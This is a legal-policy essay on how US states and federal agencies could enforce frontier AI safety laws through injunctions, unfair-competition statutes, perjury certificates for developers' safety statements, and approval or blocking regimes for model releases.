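When experts disagree, judges tend to defer to whoever seems to have authority in the field. In *Winter* the Supreme Court gave great weight to senior naval officers' statements about the training they needed. Federal courts are also especially deferential to an expert agency's scientific predictions within its specialty, as the Supreme Court explained in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste. Neither SB 1047 nor RAISE provided for an agency to examine a model and make a finding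 that the judge could rely on. An attorney general has no scientific specialty, and the defendant might well employ the most impressive experts in the case.

The wording of the duty also matters, because a judge can turn a prohibition into a clear order much more easily than a duty to try. Early drafts of SB 1047 required developers to "refrain from initiating" the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model, and its amendments replaced the phrase with a plain prohibition.

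### The prior-restraint argument

A developer would also argue that blocking a model violates the First Amendment. US courts start from a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed a threat to national security.

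The argument depends on treating a model as speech. This has some support, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue the same about weights, which researchers study and modify. It could also argue that a chatbot's answers are words that users have a right to receive.

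The state could reasonably reply that people read source code, but hardly anyone reads a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. The state would be objecting to what the model can do, such as break into a power company's network, rather than to any opinion it expresses. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). It held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but that an injunction against posting it could still be constitutional because the order was meant to protect trade secrets rather than suppress a message, and because it responded to conduct the court assumed was unlawful.

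*Bunner* doesn't fully resolve the developer's objection, though. An order issued before release may come before any unlawful conduct. An order is also harder to defend if the state objects to the content of a model's answers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, than if it objects to a model carrying out cyberattacks by itself. Whether AI output counts as speech is also unsettled. In May 2025, in a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the Character.AI chatbot's output was speech.

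Courts have occasionally allowed a prior restraint when the danger was great enough. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.

An attorney general can reduce the constitutional risk by requesting a narrower injunction. An order to fix one vulnerability before launch, as in the Future of Life Institute's first example, restricts much less speech than an open-ended ban on the model. It is also easier for a judge to write and for the developer to obey.

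### Earlier cases

No US state appears to have used an injunction to stop an AI model before its release, and close precedents from other industries are scarce. State cases usually concern products already on sale. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Black Hawk Tobacco*, for example, the state sought a preliminary injunction, mainly over violations of cigarette tax law, against a business that was already selling cigarettes on tribal land. The state got the injunction despite the seller's objection that it would cause irreparable harm.

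The closest case involves files rather than a physical product. In 2018 the company Defense Distributed planned to publish designs for 3D-printed guns online on 1 August, after the State Department agreed to lift the export restrictions that had prevented it. A group of states led by Washington State sued. On 31 July, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, issued a temporary restraining order that kept the restrictions in place, and then a preliminary injunction in late August. He accepted that the order burdened the company's First Amendment interests but found the likely harm to the states much greater.

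States have stopped a digital release hours before it was scheduled, on evidence about future harm. They had advantages that an attorney general would lack in a frontier model case. The company had announced the release date, everyone understood what a gun does, and the states were defending an existing federal restriction instead of asking a judge to create a new one. Even then, the order came a little late. The company had begun posting files on 27 July, and Pennsylvania officials reported that about 1,000 people had already downloaded plans for a semiautomatic rifle.

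## Getting an injunction when the AI law provides only fines

California's SB 53 has no injunction clause for its safety duties. Section 22757.15 of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) makes a large developer that breaks a listed duty liable for a civil penalty, which only the attorney general can sue to recover. New York's equivalent, *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets the attorney general "bring a civil action to recover a civil penalty" but doesn't mention injunctions. Section 25 of the Illinois act (Illinois General Assembly) doesn't mention them either.

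New York's June 2025 clause, as given in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), let the attorney general bring a civil action "for a violation of this article" as well as recover fines. The 2026 rewrite kept only the action for a fine.

An attorney general who wants an injunction has to rely on older, general laws. California and New York each have one that allows injunctions against businesses that break other laws. As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether either law can be used to enforce a frontier AI statute, so lawyers have to reason from cases on other subjects, such as cigarettes and health insurance.

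### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" (reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 17200*). In *Barquis v. Merchants Collection Association* (1972), the California Supreme Court interpreted "unlawful" to mean any business practice forbidden by law (quoted in California Business Lawyer's *Unfair Competition Unlawful Fraudulent Business Practice*). A plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to seek the Unfair Competition Law's remedies, which lawyers call borrowing.

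Suppose a large developer's framework promises two weeks of biological-weapons testing before each release. On Monday an employee tells the attorney general that the company will release a model on Friday after three days of tests. The attorney general's case would go like this:

1. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so releasing the model without the full test would be unlawful.
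2. The company sells access to its models, so a release is a business practice.
3. Section 17203 allows an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the attorney general can sue before Friday.
4. The judge can make any order necessary to prevent the practice, such as an order to finish the test first.

Neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act had words like "proposes to engage", so on this point the general law is better suited to stopping a release than the clauses legislators wrote for AI.

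California's Civil Code also generally forbids courts to grant an injunction to enforce a penalty, and SB 53 provides only penalties for violations of its safety duties. Section 17202 lifts that restriction in cases of unfair competition.

Courts have let plaintiffs base claims on laws that gave them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a private company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children in violation of the Penal Code. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead even though the Penal Code left enforcement to public prosecutors. Voters narrowed private suits in 2004 by requiring private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, but that limit doesn't apply to the attorney general.

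The Unfair Competition Law would also let more people sue. Section 17204 allows suits by district attorneys and by the city attorneys of some large cities, including San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A customer who lost money because of a false safety statement might also try to sue. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out a private right of action, while SB 53 does not.

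The law might also be used against frontier developers whose revenue is too low for SB 53's penalty clause to apply. If one of them published no transparency report, it would still be violating SB 53, so the attorney general could ask a judge to order it to publish one.

The Unfair Competition Law adds only small penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and up to $6,000 a day for intentionally disobeying an injunction. A developer earning an extra $10 million a day from an early release would make $6,000 in under a minute. Contempt of court would be the more serious threat, because a judge can jail people for it.

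### Whether a listed remedy excludes the others

A developer would reply that the legislature intended the fine to be the only remedy. Courts often presume that a legislature that lists one remedy meant to exclude others, particularly when the same statute creates the duty. SB 53 has an injunction clause for whistleblowers but none for its safety duties, which gives this argument some support.

The state's best answer is in section 5(c) of SB 53, which makes the act's duties cumulative with duties under other laws and provides that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York and Illinois have the same wording. A developer would argue that the clause preserves only claims that people already had, such as negligence, and that nobody had a remedy for breaking a frontier AI framework because there was no duty to follow one. The state could reply that the Unfair Competition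 Law was existing law in 2025 and has always allowed injunctions against whatever is unlawful at the time.

The Unfair Competition Law has its own, stronger cumulative clause. Under *Section 17205* (Justia, 2023), the law's remedies are in addition to those in all other state laws "unless otherwise expressly provided". The developer would therefore have to find express words in SB 53 that rule out an injunction. The closest wording is the rule that "only" the attorney general can recover the penalty, which doesn't mention other relief. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks an unfair competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 doesn't appear to do either.

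Insurance companies have made similar arguments in court. When a city attorney sued Blue Cross in 2008, the company argued that only the state's health-plan regulator could act. The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Blue Cross of California, Inc. v. Superior Court* and let the unfair competition claim continue. In *Manufacturers Life v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court found that the legislature intended remedies under the antitrust and unfair practices laws to supplement the Insurance Commissioner's powers, even though the commissioner could already seek to stop unlawful acts and suspend licenses.

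The word "only" in SB 53 makes the comparison less exact. *State of California v. Altus Finance, S.A* is closer, because there the California Supreme Court considered whether the Insurance Code gave the commissioner exclusive authority to sue over an insolvent insurer's assets. According to The UCL Practitioner's *More on California v. Altus Finance, S.A* (2005), the court separately examined each remedy the attorney general sought. A judge who did the same with SB 53 could read "only" as limiting the penalty and still allow an injunction.

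California's attorney general would probably win this argument, but the developer could still oppose a preliminary injunction. The presumption of public harm in *IT Corp.* applied to an ordinance that specifically provided for injunctions, and the developer would argue that SB 53 does not. Attorney General Bonta's November suit against OpenAI may not settle these questions, since it doesn't rely on SB 53.

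### New York and Illinois

New York's nearest equivalent is section 63(12) of the Executive Law. Allen and Vacco (2024), in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, describe it as an obscure 1956 statute that became well known when Attorney General Letitia James used it against Donald Trump. It applies to a business that engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or otherwise shows persistent fraud or illegality. The attorney general can ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop the illegal acts or the business activity itself and to order restitution and damages. New York courts have treated violations of other state laws as illegality under this section.

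The two conditions are easier to meet than they sound. The New York State Senate's *Section 63* (2025) defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so a single false safety statement could count if thousands of customers relied on it. "Persistent" includes continuing an illegal act, which could cover a framework missing from a company's website for a month.

A planned release is harder to stop. Section 63(12) lacks California's "proposes to engage" language, and it allows a court to stop the "continuance" of illegal conduct. If a company has followed its framework for two years and is about to break it for the first time, the attorney general would struggle to show repeated or persistent illegal conduct before the release.

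The section lets the attorney general gather evidence by issuing subpoenas and taking testimony. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (Public.Law) also requires the new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider passing incident reports to the attorney general.

The argument that a fine excludes other remedies is stronger in New York than in California. New York's legislature passed RAISE with an injunction clause and nine months later passed an amendment without one. The legislature has also connected other laws to section 63(12). One article of the General Business Law, on the New York State Senate's site, treats repeated violations of it as persistent illegality for the purposes of that section. The New York State Senate's *Section 15.17*, part of the state's arts law, does the same. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 604-B* goes further and allows an injunction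 without proof that anyone was injured. The amended RAISE Act contains no such clause.

The attorney general could reply that those clauses make an injunction easier to get, and that leaving them out doesn't repeal section 63(12), which RAISE's cumulative clause preserves. The argument is respectable, but a judge could reasonably decide either way.

New York's attorney general can sometimes get a similar result by agreement. When the attorney general has authority to bring a civil case to enforce a state law, including a case for a RAISE fine, Section 63(15) allows them to accept the company's written promise to stop the violation instead of suing. If the company breaks that promise, the breach counts as initial proof of a violation, which the company then has to rebut. A developer worried about bad publicity might agree to finish a test before a launch, but the section doesn't require it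 to.

Illinois law provides a weaker route to an injunction. Its Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general seek injunctions against deceptive or unfair practices, and it lists other statutes whose violation automatically counts as such a practice. SB 315 doesn't amend that list. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows changes to only two existing laws, on freedom of information and whistleblowers. The attorney general could probably use the Consumer Fraud Act against a safety statement that misled customers, but using it against a missed audit would be much harder.

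### What such an order could do

An injunction based on a borrowed violation can enforce only the duty that the developer broke. The table shows how this limit applies under California's law, which is the most favorable to the state.

| Breach | What a judge could order | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| No transparency report for a new model | Publish the report before the release or at the same time | Delays it until the report is ready |
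| Misleading statement about the model's risks | Correct the statement | Probably none |
| Promised safety test not finished | Finish the test first | Delays it by the length of the test |
| Model is above a risk level at which the framework forbids release | Follow the framework | Stops it for as long as the framework keeps that limit |
| None, because the framework sets no risk limit | Nothing | None |

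In the earlier example, Developer A had promised not to release a model above risk level X, so a court could order it not to release one, but could not give Developer B the same order. The order against A might not last, because the judge would have little left to enforce if A deleted that promise from its framework. A judge might require A to warn the attorney general before making such a change, but an order never to change the framework would go well beyond the act.

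Even a short delay can be useful. If a company has to finish two weeks of testing, it may decide to fix something or hold the model back because of the results. The attorney general would also have better evidence.

California's attorney general has one argument that doesn't depend on the developer's framework. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unfair" practices, which needn't violate any other law. The attorney general could claim that releasing a model is unfair if the company's own tests show it to be dangerous. A developer would object that a judge shouldn't use the word "unfair" to bring back the release ban that Governor Newsom vetoed. The argument would be a risky basis for an emergency order, because no court has decided whether it works against a frontier model and "unfair" is at least as vague as "unreasonable risk".

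### New York's disclosure statement

One section of the amended RAISE Act directly forbids deployment. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the act.

The statement must give the developer's business names, its main address and New York offices, and three contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who formerly owned that much of its owner or predecessors in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. (Illinois has nearly the same requirement,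 with yearly renewal.)

The fine of $1,000 a day for a missing statement also applies to a false one, for each day that the developer fails to correct it. The section doesn't set a timetable for the notice and hearing required before a fine, though the new state office can write rules that do. A developer that fails to pay its share of the costs owes the unpaid amount but no daily fine. The section also has a drafting slip, since the penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", but the act defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer".

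The daily fine is in addition to any other penalty under the act. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. That reading fits section 1427, which covers failure to transmit a required document.

These requirements don't test whether a model is safe, because the statement describes the company and doesn't have to be refiled for each model. A developer could file in January 2027, release a model it knew to be dangerous in June 2028, and comply with section 1428 the whole time. A private developer would probably have to file again if an investor bought 5% of it, but releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen wouldn't require a new filing.

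The office can decide what other information the statement must contain, so it could perhaps ask for test results. But a statement with alarming results would still be complete, so the developer could go ahead with the release.

The attorney general's strongest case for an injunction under section 63(12) might well be against a developer that has no statement. Section 1428 expressly forbids the deployment, and the illegality continues every day the model stays available. A judge could order the company to stop offering the model in New York, and the company could probably get the order lifted by filing the form and paying its share.

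## Criminal penalties for false safety statements

The state laws impose fines on companies, but criminal penalties can apply to individuals. For about six months in 2024, SB 1047 included a requirement that developers certify some safety documents under penalty of perjury. A prosecutor could therefore have charged anyone who lied in them under California's existing perjury law.

### The three certificates

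The draft that the California Legislature amended on 16 April 2024 had three certificates. The first applied to a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim before it started training a model. The developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. It also had to expect the model to be less capable than one that clearly lacked such capabilities, or than another exempt model. The exemption removed most safety duties, including the duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer had to certify the basis for its claim.

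If a developer instead claimed the exemption after training and testing, it had to certify the test methods and results no more than 30 days after release. (The draft also required this "within 90 days", without specifying when the 90 days began.) Developers of non-exempt models had to file an annual certificate describing the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results and the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The draft didn't specify who had to sign the other two certificates.

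In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. In its analysis, the committee found it confusing that developers had to judge a model "before it exists", and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a catch-22 because a developer can't test a model without training it. This was a fair complaint about the exemption, but a developer could have started training without claiming it by meeting the full safety duties instead.

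| Certificate | When it was due | Signer | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption claimed before training | Before training | Not specified | Dropped in June 2024 |
| Release certificate | Within 30 days after release | Not specified | Extended to all covered models by June, then replaced by a statement without the perjury threat in August |
| Annual certificate | Once a year, on a date set by the proposed Frontier Model Division | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Replaced by a similar statement in August |

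From June onward, both remaining certificates were due only after release, with a 30-day deadline that the law firm Orrick (2024) described in a July summary of the bill. Neither certificate could therefore have directly delayed a launch.

The committee's June amendments included one certificate that could have delayed a release, but it did not involve perjury. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. An auditor could have stopped a release by refusing to sign, without going to court. The California Legislature deleted this requirement on 3 July, about two weeks after adding it, and replaced it with a yearly audit that did not have to be completed before a release.

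### What counts as perjury in California

Section 118 of the California Penal Code covers people who certify something under penalty of perjury where state law allows it. A prosecutor must prove that the person willfully stated as true something they knew was false, and that the statement was material, meaning that it could have affected the outcome. Section 126 sets the sentence at two, three or four years, usually served in county jail.

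A prosecutor also can't prove perjury with only one witness who contradicts the defendant, according to the defense firm David P. Shapiro Law. The prosecutor needs a second witness or other evidence. If an engineer reported that the chief technology officer had lied about a safety test, the prosecutor would still have needed evidence such as the test log or an email.

If the officer certifies that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons because the company's tests found none, and a researcher gets it to help a month later, the officer hasn't committed perjury, having believed the statement. But an officer who has read a memo saying the tests stopped after three days commits perjury by certifying that the company finished them.

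The outcome is less clear if the officer signs without checking. Section 125 of the California Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. An officer who honestly believed that the tests were complete would probably still have a defense, but one who had no idea whether they were complete might not. The certificate therefore gave officers a reason to check, or at least to write "to the best of my knowledge".

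The committee's June amendments made this more concrete by requiring the certificate to describe how the signing officer verified compliance, including the materials reviewed. A prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that an officer knew a forecast of low risk was false, but much easier to prove that the officer never opened a report the certificate lists as reviewed.

### The argument about jail

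Critics attacked the perjury clause as a threat to ordinary developers. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, wrote that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz interviewed one of its partners, Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. The introduction warned that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency. Midha predicted that startup founders and academics would move elsewhere rather than risk "jail time or financial ruin".

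Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* gave the most detailed version of the argument. The trade group claimed that developers would have to anticipate every bad outcome of people using their models, and could be charged with perjury if they missed one. It quoted an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. In the example, an attacker with poor English asks a chatbot to write a professional email, then uses the email to steal passwords at a wastewater plant. Ball thought the AI company might face a perjury investigation, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber used a Mustang.

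In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, published on 1 July, State Senator Scott Wiener (2024) wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return or a driver's license application. He added that a good-faith mistake, a wrong prediction about a model's performance or harm from the model would not be enough. Brookings agreed, and noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even less often, because intent is hard to prove. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that doctors sign medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and don't go to jail when a diagnosis is wrong.

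Wiener and Brookings were right about the law, apart from the complication in section 125. In Ball's example, the company would have committed perjury only if someone there had certified something they knew to be false. Under the April draft, a developer that made an honest mistake about the pre-training exemption still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. A developer that ignored a danger that another developer or a standards body had already identified would have lost the exemption, but carelessness alone would not have made its claim perjury.

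The critics had a better point about the certificate due before training. A company would have had to make claims, under threat of a felony charge, about the abilities of a model it hadn't built. Even if it could never be convicted for an honest guess, its lawyers would have worried about how the guess might look later. But the committee had already dropped that certificate by the time Wiener wrote the letter.

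Brookings also reported a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a company. The worry has some basis because perjury is an ordinary crime. Only the attorney general could have sued over SB 1047's safety duties, but any of California's 58 elected district attorneys with jurisdiction could have charged an officer with perjury over a certificate. Winning would have been difficult, but an investigation alone could have been expensive and frightening, and it would have attracted a lot of attention if the accused ran research at a famous AI company.

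Brookings, however, thought that an intentional lie about a safety protocol might deserve criminal liability because the potential harms are so large, even if prosecutors seldom brought charges. This is hard to dispute in principle, because it would be odd to threaten a doctor with a felony for lying on a leave form but not an executive for lying about whether a model can help make a pathogen.

### How the perjury clause came out

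In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to remove "criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'", which it considered unnecessary to the bill's main goals. Anthropic listed this request among its minor changes.

Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the perjury clause, along with other provisions that Anthropic and others had opposed. Calvin summarized the result as "no new criminal liability". The certificates became statements of compliance, which developers would send to the attorney general.

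The statements kept most of the certificates' content. The bill that the California Legislature passed required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement each year, and another within 30 days after a model's first release or first use for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The signer still had to describe how they had verified compliance. The new version was stricter in two ways, because it specified who had to sign the release statement and the 30-day deadline could start before release. The June text had done neither. A company that used a model in its own business for two months before launch would probably have had to provide the signed statement a month before launch.

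The penalty for lying is less clear. Tech Policy Press described the amendment as replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Wiener argued in his press release that a civil penalty would deter lying to the government well enough. But the passed bill has no separate fine for a false statement of compliance, and the main fine has a harm condition. If an officer lied and no harm resulted, the attorney general could not have collected that fine, but could have asked a judge to order a correction.

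Section 22607(a)(3) of the bill also forbade false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only those that already violated the state's competition laws "or any other provision of state law".

Calvin wrote that the new statements conformed with existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, and Brookings described that law as civil. Neither named a statute, but the most likely candidate, section 115 of the California Penal Code, is criminal. It makes it a felony, with a sentence of up to three years, to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. KEG Lawyers, a defense firm, lists this as a separate offense from perjury. A safety statement may not count as an instrument, though in 2004 a California appeal court held that false fishing records filed with a state agency did. If a court took the same view of safety statements,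 removing the perjury clause would have done little to reduce the criminal risk to an executive who lied in one.

### The auditor's penalty and its wrong number

SB 1047 also required yearly outside audits, and section 22603(e)(7) prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the audit report. But the penalty clause referred to an auditor's violation of paragraph (6), which required the developer to publish the report. Presumably the drafters added or moved a paragraph and forgot to update the cross-reference.

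The mistake would probably not have let a dishonest auditor escape liability. The clause also fines an auditor who intentionally or recklessly violates any other paragraph of the audit rules, and a knowing misrepresentation is intentional. The amount of the fine is a bigger problem, because the clause sets the $50,000 limit for "a first violation of Section 22604", which covers only operators of computing clusters. An auditor could have argued that the bill set no fine for an auditor's first offense.

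The auditor's fine did not depend on harm. So if the developer's chief technology officer and the auditor had told the same lie about a safety test and nobody was hurt, the attorney general could have tried to fine the auditor but not the developer.

### The civil rules that followed

The later state measures fine companies for false statements even if no harm results. They differ mainly in what the attorney general must prove about the company's state of mind.

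The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the act required. The state would have had to prove knowledge, as in a perjury case, but by the lower civil standard of proof.

A developer can violate California's SB 53 without knowing that its statement is false. The law exempts only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. If an executive sincerely but wrongly announces that all tests are complete, without having asked anyone, the statement probably isn't reasonable and so would violate SB 53. Under the June 2025 RAISE text, the developer could have argued that it didn't know the statement was false.

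Lawmakers added the good-faith exemption after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's previous vote on the bill, and in the same period cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's 11 September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's rewritten act has the same kind of exemption, and the Illinois rule is nearly the same.

SB 53's rule also applies outside official documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. The exemption will be easiest to use when a framework is ambiguous. If a company announces that it followed its framework and a watchdog reads the text differently, the company can defend the announcement by showing that its reading was reasonable. It could still face a fine for failing to follow the framework, because the exemption covers only statements.

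The next table compares the penalties under each measure for the same hypothetical lie. A company's chief technology officer knowingly states, in a document the measure requires, that the company finished its promised tests for biological-weapons risks, when it actually stopped them early. Nobody is hurt, and it is the company's first violation. The table excludes any penalty for failing to finish the tests.

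| Measure | Most the company could owe for the lie | Penalty for the officer under the measure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | 10% of non-labor development cost | Two to four years for perjury |
| SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | No fine unless there is an imminent risk | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (repealed) | $10 million | None |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | $1 million | None |
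| California SB 53 | $1 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | None |

Other laws could still apply to the officer. New York makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, and from 2027 that could apply to incident reports sent to the state's new AI office. In California, section 115 might cover the reports and risk summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. Neither law fits well if the company publishes a false transparency report only on its own website.

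### The comparison with company accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each periodic financial report. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so willfully, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

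Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the certificate has to accompany the report, so officers must decide whether to sign before investors see the numbers. Drafts of SB 1047 required a signature, but as late as a month after the model's public release. A drafter who wanted the threat of prosecution to affect the launch could require the signed certificate before release.

Financial accounts are also easier to certify than safety. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, and auditors have applied them for decades. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether a model poses an unreasonable risk, so a certificate that a model is safe would mostly record an opinion. A certificate stating which tests the company ran, when it ran them, and what the results were would be closer to certified accounts.

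Knowledge is hard to prove, even with good rules. Richard Scrushy, former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the company's accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. One of the five, Weston Smith, went to prison after pleading guilty to false certification and other charges.

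### What the removal cost

Brookings concluded that removing the perjury penalty might not make much difference because convictions were already so rare. That may understate the loss, since convictions could be rare because prosecutors ignore the crime or because most people tell the truth when they have to sign under penalty of perjury.

Suppose that skipping a two-week test brings in an extra $140 million of profit, and that the officer who lies about it owns 0.5% of the company. The officer's share of the profit is $700,000, while their share of the fine is $5,000 if the attorney general wins the $1 million maximum under SB 53. The company might also fire the officer, but it might equally welcome the profit. Even a 1% chance of two years in jail, which the company couldn't serve for them, would probably worry most executives more than losing $5,000.

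Personal liability would also have affected staff below the officer who signed. A chief technology officer who has to sign usually asks the heads of the testing teams to confirm their parts in writing first. This gives a worried engineer a chance to object and leaves records that an attorney general can later demand. The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed would have kept some of this effect, because it still required an officer to sign. SB 53 doesn't require any officer to sign the framework or the transparency report.

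A perjury threat also has drawbacks. Some officers would hedge every sentence until the state learned very little from the certificate, and some good candidates might refuse the job. The threat also does nothing to restrain a company that is honest about a dangerous model.

Removing the perjury penalty probably did little harm in the cases that Y Combinator and the Chamber of Progress described, since honest misjudgments were never perjury. It did more harm in the rarer case of an executive who knows that a test failed or never happened and is willing to lie about it. The state can win a case under SB 53's civil rule more easily than a perjury case, but the civil rule leaves that executive with almost nothing to lose personally. A future bill could keep the civil rule and also require a short factual certificate, signed under penalty of perjury before release, that lists the tests, their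 dates and their results. If the bill also allowed injunctions, the state could prove a missing certificate much more easily than an unreasonable risk in the days before a launch.

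## Letting a federal agency block a release

To stop a release, a state attorney general has to find evidence, file a lawsuit and persuade a judge, and the developer can release its model at any time before the judge rules. Congress could instead let a federal agency decide. The developer would then have to either wait for the agency's approval or obey its order and challenge it in court afterward.

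None of the state measures lets an agency block a model because it looks dangerous, and Senator Wiener said in May 2024 that he had rejected licensing for SB 1047. Several federal proposals since 2025 would give a federal agency that power, but none has become law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nonetheless took two frontier models off the market, probably under an export control law.

### Who has to act first

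An approval requirement forbids a release until an agency agrees to it. A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. If the agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market, so the company has to produce the evidence and bears the cost of any delay.

Under a system of blocking orders, a company can release without asking permission but must stop if the agency orders it to. In March 2019, after two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, without needing a judge's approval. The agency lifted the order 20 months later.

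US merger law falls between these two approaches. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The government has to sue to stop the merger, but the waiting period gives it time to read the documents first. A similar rule for AI would give an attorney general the advance notice that the state measures lack.

| Rule | If the government does nothing | Who has to go to court |
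|---|---|---|
| Injunction sought by an attorney general | The release goes ahead | The attorney general, ideally before the release |
| Notice and a waiting period | The release goes ahead after the wait | The government, during the wait |
| Blocking order | The release goes ahead | The developer, after the order |
| Approval requirement | The release does not go ahead | The developer, after a refusal or a long silence |

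The choice between a court injunction, an approval requirement and an agency blocking order matters most when the evidence is weak. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, an attorney general who sues to stop its release will probably lose, and the developer can release it. Under an approval requirement, the same uncertainty prevents the release. An agency that issues a blocking order has to justify it, but judges usually defer to the agency's technical predictions.

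### Compulsory testing without a verdict

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a federal testing bill on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a program for testing systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the program needed, which could include code, training data and model weights.

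Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy such a system without complying with those duties. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum, whereas under SB 53 a judge can order at most $1 million for a violation. A developer that skipped the program and kept its model on sale for 30 days would owe at least $30 million.

The bill doesn't provide for an approval, though it resembles an approval requirement. The program would test a model and give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the Secretary couldn't reject the model. A developer that had cooperated fully could therefore release it the day after the department found it dangerous.

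Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly said that the bill gives the department no power of regulatory oversight, but called the duty to provide information, with its penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme". That seems partly right. A developer can't deploy a model while refusing a valid request for materials, so the Secretary could delay a launch by requesting more. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and leaves unclear whether a developer has participated while tests are still running. It also has no appeal procedure of its own, so a developer would presumably have to sue under general administrative law.

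The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system that includes licensing requirements. So the bill is better understood as a way to gather evidence for a future power to block releases than as a grant of that power.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes section 3(c) as the order's most important clause because it rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

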